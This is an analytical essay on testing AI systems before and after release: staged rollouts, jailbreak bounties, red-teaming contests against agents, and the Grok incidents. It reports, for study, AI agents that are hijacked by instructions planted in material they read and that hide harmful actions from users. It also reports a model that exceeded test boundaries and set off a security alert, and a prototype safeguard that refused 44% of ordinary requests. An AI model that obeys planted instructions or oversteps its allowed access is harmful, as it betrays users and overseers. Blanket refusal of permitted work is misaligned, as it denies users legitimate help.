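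Replaying earlier users' questions through a new model could replace part of the first stage of a rollout, and no user would receive a bad answer. But like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, a replay relies on later questions resembling earlier ones and on the developer knowing which faults to look for. It could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy if OpenAI had included a good test for it. Without one, the replies would probably have looked fine.

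Small tests can also cause harm beyond the group of testers. During one of the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's systems. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that models had exceeded the intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners. Some cyber tests use weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do, so limiting the number of testers doesn't by itself limit what the model can reach.

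### Can an algorithm choose the stages?

Many companies choose the size of each stage by rough guidelines. Apple's App Store, for instance, offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the next stage's size from the results so far. It is designed to expand the release as fast as possible without exceeding an agreed amount of harm.

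They treat this as a *batched bandit* problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to learn which machine pays best while spending money on them. "Batched" means the company chooses for a whole group of users at once and sees the results before choosing for the next group.

For each user who gets the new version, let Y(1) be the outcome with that version and Y(0) the outcome she would have had with the old one. Adding up Y(1) − Y(0) over all these users gives the total effect R, which is negative if the new version has done more harm than good. The company chooses a budget B, also negative, and a small risk δ of exceeding it. After T stages, the release should satisfy:

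P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so the algorithm estimates the difference by comparing the new version's users with the control group. It also divides the risk among the stages. If Δ₁ is the risk allowed in the first stage, Δ₂ in the second, and so on, then:

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

With ten equal stages and an overall risk of 5%, each stage is allowed a risk of about 0.51%. Before each stage, the algorithm calculates the largest group that would keep the risk below that limit, up to half of the available users. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

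Suppose Marrow's owners will tolerate 50 extra bad answers from an update, and the early stages have already used up 20. On a pessimistic estimate, the update causes three extra bad answers per 1,000 conversations. The next stage could then have about 10,000 conversations, because those would use up the remaining 30. If later results were better, the pessimistic estimate would fall and the stages could grow. (The real calculation also allows for chance variation within the next stage.)

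Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. They allowed a 5% risk of exceeding the budget, and in four settings the releases exceeded it in only about 1.2% of 5,000 runs. When they simulated a version that started badly and improved, saving part of the budget for later stages let the release expand faster once the version had become good.

The researchers had only group-level statistics for a six-stage release at LinkedIn, so they simulated the individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their stages without a formal budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it saved some budget for later. This suggests that the algorithm produces sensible schedules, though not that it would have prevented more harm than the data scientists did.

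The method failed, as Li and colleagues expected, when the new version became steadily worse. It estimates the harm in the next stage from the earlier ones, so it kept giving the new version to users on the assumption that the harm would stay the same. A chatbot that slowly encourages a delusion could cause this problem.

The method also assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users' results. A jailbreak that spreads on social media breaks this assumption. Tay also broke it if it learned abuse from some users and repeated it to others. Groups of 500 would almost never reveal a one-in-a-million failure, so the algorithm would mostly respond to ordinary complaints.

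Above all, the company has to choose an outcome that measures the harm. If OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as the outcome for its GPT-4o update, the algorithm would probably have counted the flattery as an improvement and given the update to more people sooner.

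## Can a crowd test an AI system without a general release?

A developer can have hundreds or thousands of outsiders attack an AI system without releasing it for general use. Bounties and contests of this kind have found serious jailbreaks at little risk to the public. They reveal much less about ordinary use, because all the participants are trying to make the system fail.

### Anthropic's closed bounty and open demo

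Anthropic tested a new safeguard, called "constitutional classifiers", on two crowds. These classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes using a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

The first crowd took part in a bug bounty that drew 800 applications, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic invited 405 people, whom it chose for their experience, free time and ethical judgement. They had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

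In two months, nobody got all ten answers by defeating the classifiers. Nine of the 113 reports contained more than six answers. One appeared to contain all ten, but a mistake in Anthropic's setup had let some text through after a classifier flagged the answer. The classifiers had worked, but that would make no difference to a real attacker.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company then ran a demo open to anyone for a week that February, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

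| | Closed bounty | Open demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Volume | 113 reports | More than 300,000 chats |
| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Participants who got every answer | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

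More people may have tried the demo than the table suggests, because Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question.

### Did the open crowd do better?

The invited experts and the public attacked different systems, so the results don't establish that the public found what the experts had missed. The closed bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and that strictness made it harder to get past. The demo seems to have used a later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in Anthropic's tests.

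The demo's attackers also got more help than the bounty testers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while most bounty testers got feedback once and then had a single retry. A criminal would have no grader and might have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

Luck could explain part of the difference. If testers found an average of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on both systems, the closed bounty's 4,720 hours would still have had a 28% chance of producing none. Luck is a less likely explanation for the four complete sets of answers, since the same calculation gives less than a 1% chance of seeing none in the bounty. The looser safeguard and the quick grader probably mattered. The larger number of people may have mattered too, since adding testers tends to uncover more than adding hours, but these two tests can't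 separate the causes.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that got only some of the answers would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. At that rate, someone who needed detailed answers for ten independent steps would get all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). This is a fair argument about novices, but an expert stuck on one step may need only one answer.

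### What did the later bounties find?

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how four versions of the classifiers held up against paid red-teamers. In the paper, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail, and as universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

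| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of which universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, after about 1,736 hours of attacks. But the numbers are so small that it may be no safer than the version before it. If the two were equally easy to break, the production version would have had one high-risk jailbreak or none about half the time. The improvement over the oldest version is more convincing, since luck alone would produce it only about 12% of the time.

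The third version shows how a clean result can mislead. Its 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty had shown that the system could resist the people who entered for the prizes on offer, but not that it could resist the stronger attackers available.

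Some bounties also start too late to protect the first users. On 5 September, OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, four weeks after the company released the model.

### From DEF CON to contests against AI agents

The best-known early contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations.

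Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and the winners got a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. If everyone had one turn, they spent at most 1,870 hours in total. That is about half the effort that went into Anthropic's demo, although the contest had more than six times as many people. According to CyberScoop, the contest showed wide gaps in the models' safeguards. Contestants had enough time to find easy gaps, but not to spend days on a hard one.

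The 2024 contest used a single model. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the contest as less flashy and more concerned with how people report flaws, and CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is one winner's account. Participants had to find flaws that the model card, the developer's description of the model, didn't cover. Because this rule rewards finding new flaws over demonstrating documented ones, a similar rule might have paid Galactica's critics very little.

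The security company Gray Swan organised a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute as a sponsor and judge. The targets were AI agents, systems that can use tools such as email or a hospital's database to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models, some of them unreleased, for a share of $171,800. The organisers hid the models' names.

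The contest had 44 scenarios. In one, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. The records and tools were simulated, so a successful attack harmed nobody. An automated judge assessed each result, and participants could appeal to human experts.

They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The report gives a higher average, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions. By that measure, the success rate was 5.7% for direct requests to the agent and 27.1% for indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Every model failed at least once in every kind of scenario it faced.

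### Attacks that work on many models

The organisers of the 2025 contest then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which hadn't taken part. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that beat the strongest models usually beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A developer can therefore learn something about an unreleased model from attacks a crowd has found on other companies' models.

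*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that tested only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

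The organisers again replayed a selection of successful attacks. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those found on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A strong model may therefore resist every attack that a crowd found on a weak one and still have serious faults.

The number of successes also overstates how many different faults the crowd found. One person wrote the whole of the largest family of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest might have missed its most widely useful attack, even with 463 others taking part.

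*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes another 2026 contest, in which participants entered 21 automated attackers and 20 defenders, all using the same OpenAI model. The organisers could run the same attackers against another model, which would make a fairer comparison than inviting a new crowd each time. The results would still depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. In a preliminary test, the organisers' own attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and never in three others.

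### What a contest leaves out

A contest can reproduce the size of a hostile crowd and some of its variety. Anthropic's invited testers included professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. In some ways, a contest is easier for attackers than a public release. Anthropic left its demo unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

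A closed bounty includes almost no ordinary use. The prototype in this one refused 44% of normal traffic, but the testers had no reason to complain, since even a chatbot that refused everything would have met the bounty's standard perfectly. Customers would have noticed the refusals within minutes.

Anthropic used another method to measure overblocking in the production version. For a month from December 2025, it ran the new classifiers in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a practice called shadow deployment. The classifiers would have blocked 0.05% of requests, so the false positive rate was probably no higher than that. A shadow deployment can reveal overblocking before it affects customers.

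Contests are also a poor way to find slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, because contestants don't set out to experience them. In the follow-up described by Dziemian and colleagues, the attacker had only one chance to influence the agent's next turn and couldn't adapt to its response.

Simulated tools make contests safer but less realistic. Attackers in the follow-up could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, information a real attacker usually wouldn't have. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, which used material from real coding sessions, compared with 4.8% in the other scenarios where agents used software tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more conversations like the coding ones in their safety training. But real use could also bring failures that the contests didn't include, because a customer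 may connect an agent to a combination of email, calendar and bank account that no organiser thought of.

Attackers who want to keep their jailbreaks secret won't enter either, and some of them will have skills or targets that the honest testers lack.

### Who gets paid?

Anthropic's demo began without a prize. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". Two days after opening the demo, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It later paid the other two successful participants. All four successes came after the offer, but the participants would also have had more practice by then.

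The payments averaged about $15 an hour across everyone's estimated effort, but 335 of the 339 people received nothing. The closed bounty averaged about $20 an hour. Paying only for results is cheap for the company and rewards skill, but most testers go unpaid. Paying by the hour would be fairer to them but might attract people who only want to log hours.

Prizes also influence what testers look for. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that the best reports in the closed bounty mostly exploited the scoring system instead of defeating the safeguards. If only the first winner gets the full prize, other testers have less reason to keep looking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, with possible smaller awards for partial success, but the company would presumably want to know about a second one too, especially if it used a different weakness.

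In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. A bigger prize may attract more skilled people, but the hours they spend aren't public, so it is hard to say whether the prize pays them well.

### Who can publish the results?

OpenAI's biology bounties require testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. For GPT-5.5, it covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. There is an obvious case for keeping a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but an agreement this broad also stops testers from warning the public if the company is slow to fix a fault, or even from saying that they found one. OpenAI didn't mention in its July announcement whether anyone had won.

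A company can publish results without publishing the attacks. Anthropic reported the number of successes in its demo three days after the demo closed. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They made only 95 attacks public, all of them on Qwen, and none of these worked on the closed models.

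Bounty rules also determine which faults people can be paid to report to the developer. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks, which it leaves to private campaigns. It accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent only if they work at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check, but an attack that works once in a hundred attempts could still hurt many people if someone sends it to thousands of agents. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, and one of its aims is to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

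A developer's own tests can also miss old jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), the AI security programme 0DIN claims that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. Nobody independent seems to have checked this. The claim doesn't contradict the finding of Anthropic's bounty, which had turned up no universal jailbreaks, because the 11 may have been narrower. If the claim is right, Anthropic could have tested for all 11 before launch, provided it knew about them.

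### What legal protection do testers have?

Trying to jailbreak a chatbot without an invitation often breaks its terms of use, so the company could close the person's account or perhaps sue. A bounty gives testers permission, but only within its rules. The garden centres could invite people to attack Marrow, for example, and still object if someone downloaded their customers' addresses.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers persuading a chatbot to write something vile. A company can give testers more certainty by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for honest testing.

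Registration helps address the usual objection that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Anthropic requires testers in its security bounty to use a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their username, presumably so that it can tell them apart from attackers. This may deter people who want to stay anonymous, such as a tester whose employer would disapprove.

A company also can't give permission on behalf of anyone else. In its safety bounty, OpenAI tells people who test agents' connections to third-party tools to follow those tools' terms of service. A tester who wanted to see whether an agent could be tricked into moving money from a bank account would probably need the bank's permission as well.

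## What does it cost when faults reach the public before they are fixed?

A fault that people find within minutes can still do enormous harm if the developer takes weeks to fix it. The total depends on how many bad outputs the system produces, how much harm each one does, and how long they continue:

harm ≈ (harm per bad output) × (bad outputs per day) × (days to discovery + days to repair)

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, has had one failure that lasted hours and another that lasted weeks.

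### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts were public, so people noticed quickly. xAI said the same day that it was removing them and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find faults and update the model quickly.

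xAI apologised late that Friday, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. Old code in the update had made Grok susceptible to what users were already posting on X, including extremist views. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* gives the start as about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so the update would have been live until about 3 p.m. the next day.

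The fault may have been live for longer than sixteen hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that instruction helped cause the posts, part of the fault was live for about a day or more before the update.

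xAI said the cause had nothing to do with the underlying language model. But the day after the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to steer Grok between two political extremes by changing its instructions, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have been talking about Grok's politics in general, so this doesn't refute the company's account. It does suggest that removing the old code hadn't solved everything.

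xAI still fixed this fairly quickly. It is unclear how many antisemitic posts Grok made or how many people read them, but the harm would clearly have been much greater if they had continued for a month. Czopek's article described four incidents of Grok posting false or offensive things, so xAI's earlier fixes evidently hadn't prevented later failures.

### Millions of sexualised images

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users didn't need a jailbreak and could type a request such as "put her in a bikini". They flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly.

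The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, studied a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over about 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The estimate includes men and children, which partly explains why it is higher than others. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, about 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children, or one every 41 seconds.

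The sample was large enough that the sampling error on the three million is only about 30,000. The figure for children is less certain because it comes from only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age or content could matter more. CCDH also didn't assess whether people had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so three million is not a count of victims.

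Users discovered the trick almost immediately. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that they had found it by the end of December and that Musk at first joined in by reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and on 14 January added technical limits on undressing people.

Even if nobody had reported the fault until the end of December, about 2.2 million of the three million images would have come after the report, assuming Grok made them at a steady rate. The true share was probably higher, since more people would have tried the feature as they heard about it.

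Charging for access reduced the number of people who could make the images, but Grok still made them for people who paid. Engadget wrote that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in images after 14 January. The fix therefore took at least two weeks on X and longer in the app.

Musk's reposts also make it hard to say how far this was an unintended failure. He evidently thought some bikini pictures were funny, but that doesn't mean he wanted the rest. Either way, xAI plainly knew what the feature could do, so more reports from users would have taught it very little.

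The pressure to act came from outside the company. The New York Times reported a global outcry from victims and regulators, and The Independent described the January restrictions as a response to the outrage. X also blocked the feature where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Public release helped produce that pressure, but largely because so many people had already been harmed.

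### Do repairs last?

xAI could at least turn off a feature. A jailbreak is harder to repair because stopping one prompt may leave a slightly different one working. In 2023, jailbreaks that people had shared online worked about two thirds of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in March and June, but only about a tenth of the time on the November version. Rewording them or adding a few typing errors made many of them work again.

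Safety classifiers also go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The team then retrained the detector every week on its own earlier verdicts, without any new human labels. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless requests. This works if jailbreaks change gradually, but a completely new kind could get past the detector and never enter its training data. To find new kinds, the team built a second system, which attaches a suspicious phrase to several questions known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. The team assumed that attackers weren't trying to beat the detector, so a detector in real use might go out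 of date faster.

More recent tests give mixed results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which describes a system for rebuilding attacks from research papers, reports that the strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models.

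A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on what researchers count as a success. Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, hadn't refused a harmful request. By their standard, only 73 fully answered the question, but an automatic judge from an earlier benchmark would have counted about 305 as successes. Some old jailbreaks may therefore look more durable than they are, because the model responds without giving the attacker much help. Some small models also "resisted" complicated attacks only because they couldn't follow the instructions, so larger models may not resist the same attacks.

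The engineering consortium MLCommons had trouble reproducing some published attack success rates for its own benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests this is partly because some attacks are several years old and newer models may be less susceptible to them.

How long a published jailbreak keeps working probably depends heavily on the developer, since FAR.AI got very different results for four companies' models. None of these studies measured how long a jailbreak kept working on a given service after publication, so we can't estimate a typical repair time from them.

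A newer model may also be less resistant to attack than the one before. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on two kinds of attack. Attempts succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. A single persuasive message worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. These were individual successes, so they don't show that universal jailbreaks had become easier to find. But they fit OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 was also less resistant in early tests.

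Chance in training may explain some of this variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. When two models shared the same pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, and differed only in the order of examples in later training, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one was also the most effective on the other 67% of the time. For models pretrained separately on the same data, with different random starting points and orders, the figure was 27%.

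Old jailbreaks can survive a new training run. The prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. The new run mostly changed which prompts ranked highest. The models had only about a billion parameters, and commercial ones may behave differently, but developers would be wise to retest every known jailbreak on each new model.

### What a developer can't take back

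A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's instructions, retrain its safety classifier, or shut it down. Piet and colleagues point out that a separate classifier is much quicker to update than the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and return it with a stricter classifier because every customer was using copies that the company ran.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the old version. They can leave off the developer's classifier, change the instructions, or train the model to refuse less. They can also spend months on their own computers looking for jailbreaks without the developer noticing.

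If the developer publishes a safer version, people who want the fix may install it, but an attacker who wants to use the fault has no reason to. People can make more copies of the old version as long as one remains, so it may never disappear, even if the developer finds the fault on the first day and responds perfectly.

Open weights have advantages. Researchers can run and study the model themselves, businesses can keep using it if its developer closes, and outsiders can develop their own repairs. Hosting also gives one company, or a government that can pressure it, the power to take a useful tool away from everyone, as Fable 5's users learned. But releasing weights can't be undone, which is a reason to test much more strictly beforehand, because monitoring and quick repairs can't make up for mistakes later.

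Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't remove everything it has already produced. X could stop Grok from making new images, but people may already have saved and shared the old ones.

### The argument for learning in public

OpenAI defends iterative deployment on the grounds that each release teaches it how to make the next one safer, and that gradual progress gives society time to adjust. The case for finding faults this way seems to need four premises:

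1. Some faults appear only in real use.
2. The harms from early releases are small and reversible.
3. Developers repair the faults that people find.
4. Waiting has costs of its own.

If all four are true, a developer that waits for a perfect system will learn slowly and keep something useful from people, without preventing much harm.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) gives a more general reason to take the argument seriously. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its social effects will be. By the time people know, they may depend on it so heavily that it is hard to change. Trying to predict the effects helps, but surprises will remain. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing new technology gradually, watching what happens and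 adapting it.

Some faults can only be found through real use. Nobody can anticipate every question that millions of people will ask, or see how a chatbot affects someone over a year without letting it run for a year. But a release doesn't have to reach everyone to provide real use. As the arithmetic for staged rollouts showed, a small group often finds a common fault nearly as soon as the whole public would. The problem with Grok's image feature could have been found without even a small release, by one employee spending a morning trying tasteless edits on a colleague's photo.

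The second premise holds for a silly answer about pizza, but not for someone who is poisoned after taking a chatbot's advice or a child whose altered photo circulates at school. Small harms can also add up. An error that wastes ten minutes for each of a million people wastes about 19 years in total. The word "early" is also misleading when a feature goes to an entire social network on its first day.

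Grok is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. Repair takes money, expertise and willingness, and the public can't directly supply any of these. Complaints may make a company more willing to fix a fault, but the company may also find that the faulty version attracts more attention than a safe one would. The evidence from jailbreaks is less discouraging. Some developers have clearly made their models much harder to break, although old attacks still work on other models and new versions are sometimes easier to break than earlier ones. A repair can also make a model worse for ordinary users, as Fable 5's extra false positives did.

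The fourth premise is probably right, but how much it matters depends on what is being delayed. If a chatbot gives doctors better advice than they have now, patients could die because of a month's delay. It is hard to think of anyone who would have been seriously harmed by waiting a month for Grok to be able to edit photos of strangers to show them in swimwear. The harms may also fall on different people, since a company loses sales by launching late, while an early launch may hurt people who were never its customers.

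The argument for public release is strongest when the product is useful, its faults are modest, and the developer wants to fix them and can do so quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's limited tests suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit of learning from outsiders before a public launch.

### Who agreed to take part?

Van de Poel describes the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because people will experience effects that nobody could predict. Engineers may not think of it as an experiment, and the public may not know it is one. He draws on the ethics of medical research to work out when such an experiment would be acceptable.

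Medical researchers normally need each participant's informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule doesn't transfer well to technology, because it can be impossible to identify everyone who will be affected, and letting each of them veto a project could block enormous benefits. The information people would need to give consent may also not exist yet. Users who accept a chatbot's terms of service may have agreed to some risks, but they can hardly have understood a fault the developer hadn't found.

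He proposes 16 conditions instead. Seven are about preventing harm, such as first looking for other ways to learn about the risks, monitoring the results, being willing to stop, and scaling up deliberately. Two more require a reasonable expectation of benefit and a clear division of responsibility. The other seven concern autonomy and fairness, including approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a say for the people affected, and the ability to withdraw.

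The Grok images show how different these conditions can look to a user and to somebody who never chose to take part.

| Condition | The person asking for the image | The person in the photo |
|---|---|---|
| People know about the experiment | Could see what Grok was producing | Might learn of it only after seeing the image |
| They can influence it | Could stop making requests or send feedback | Could complain, usually after the harm |
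| They can withdraw | Could stop using Grok | Could leave X, but others could still use the photo |
| Vulnerable people get extra protection | – | An estimated 23,000 images showed children |
| Risks and benefits are fairly shared | Got the amusement | Bore most of the harm |
| Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | Suffered little harm | Others might keep copies; the January restrictions included no compensation |

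Some AI experiments are hard to leave, even for their users. *Moving out of the Human Vivarium* (Mollen, 2023) examines the right to withdraw from "live-in laboratories", whose residents are constantly exposed to experiments and data collection. A resident who wants to leave the study may have to move out. Someone who dislikes a new AI feature in a search engine has a less drastic problem, but may find the feature hard to avoid if their employer, school and doctor all rely on the same service.

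OpenAI may pay a researcher $50,000 for reporting a qualifying jailbreak, but someone harmed by a fault has no comparable payment to claim automatically. They might sue, if they can afford to and can prove that the chatbot caused the harm. If companies had to pay for harm caused by their unfinished products, they would have a stronger reason to test them before release. But they might also withhold useful products, particularly if courts held them responsible for every bad decision a user made.

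Van de Poel regards his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a launch need not meet them all, and he expects people to argue about how they apply. Marrow hardly needs a vote in parliament, but the garden centres could tell customers that it is new, let them talk to a person instead, and pay the medical bills of anyone who eats laburnum, a poisonous plant, on its advice. These steps would be fairly easy for the garden centres but much harder to arrange for millions of strangers whose photos are already online.

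### When one failure could be catastrophic

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and have another chance. If a model helps somebody release a deadly virus, the developer may find out within hours which safeguard failed and can then block the prompt, but that won't stop the virus from spreading.

If a catastrophic fault appears only in real use, the first evidence of it may be the catastrophe. A record of safe releases provides little reassurance. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a developer could easily make 20 or 30 releases without seeing any sign of trouble, but the chance of at least one disaster in 50 releases is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

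Delay still has a cost, but even a very small chance of a large enough disaster can outweigh it. If a month's delay costs $100 million and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in 100,000. These figures are invented, and developers can't measure risks that finely. For this reason, Van de Poel asks whether it is reasonable to expect any benefits, rather than requiring a precise balance of risks and benefits. He relies on containment, gradual growth and resilience to limit the damage.

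Consent also becomes harder to obtain. A person who uses a flawed chatbot mostly takes a risk for herself, whereas a pandemic would affect people who had never heard of the model. Van de Poel similarly distinguishes individual risks, such as those from an ingredient in sunscreen, from collective ones, such as a nuclear meltdown. People can hardly withdraw from collective risks.

Defenders of iterative deployment reasonably reply that a developer that releases weaker systems first may find dangerous faults before its systems can do much harm, which is better than keeping everything secret until a very powerful model is ready. This depends on weak systems failing in similar ways to strong ones. A jailbreak for one model may well give a useful warning about the next, but studying a model that can't plan a cyberattack won't show how a successor that can plan one will behave.

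Van de Poel also warns against concentrating on thrilling but unlikely disasters. His example is "grey goo", tiny self-copying robots that consume the planet, which he thinks distracted people from more important questions about nanotechnology. Someone preoccupied with AI-made viruses might likewise have ignored Grok's image feature until it was too late. But a developer can use different rules for different dangers. It could let the public find awkward answers about houseplants, but give only a small group of testers access to a model that might help someone make a virus, behind safeguards it can still change.
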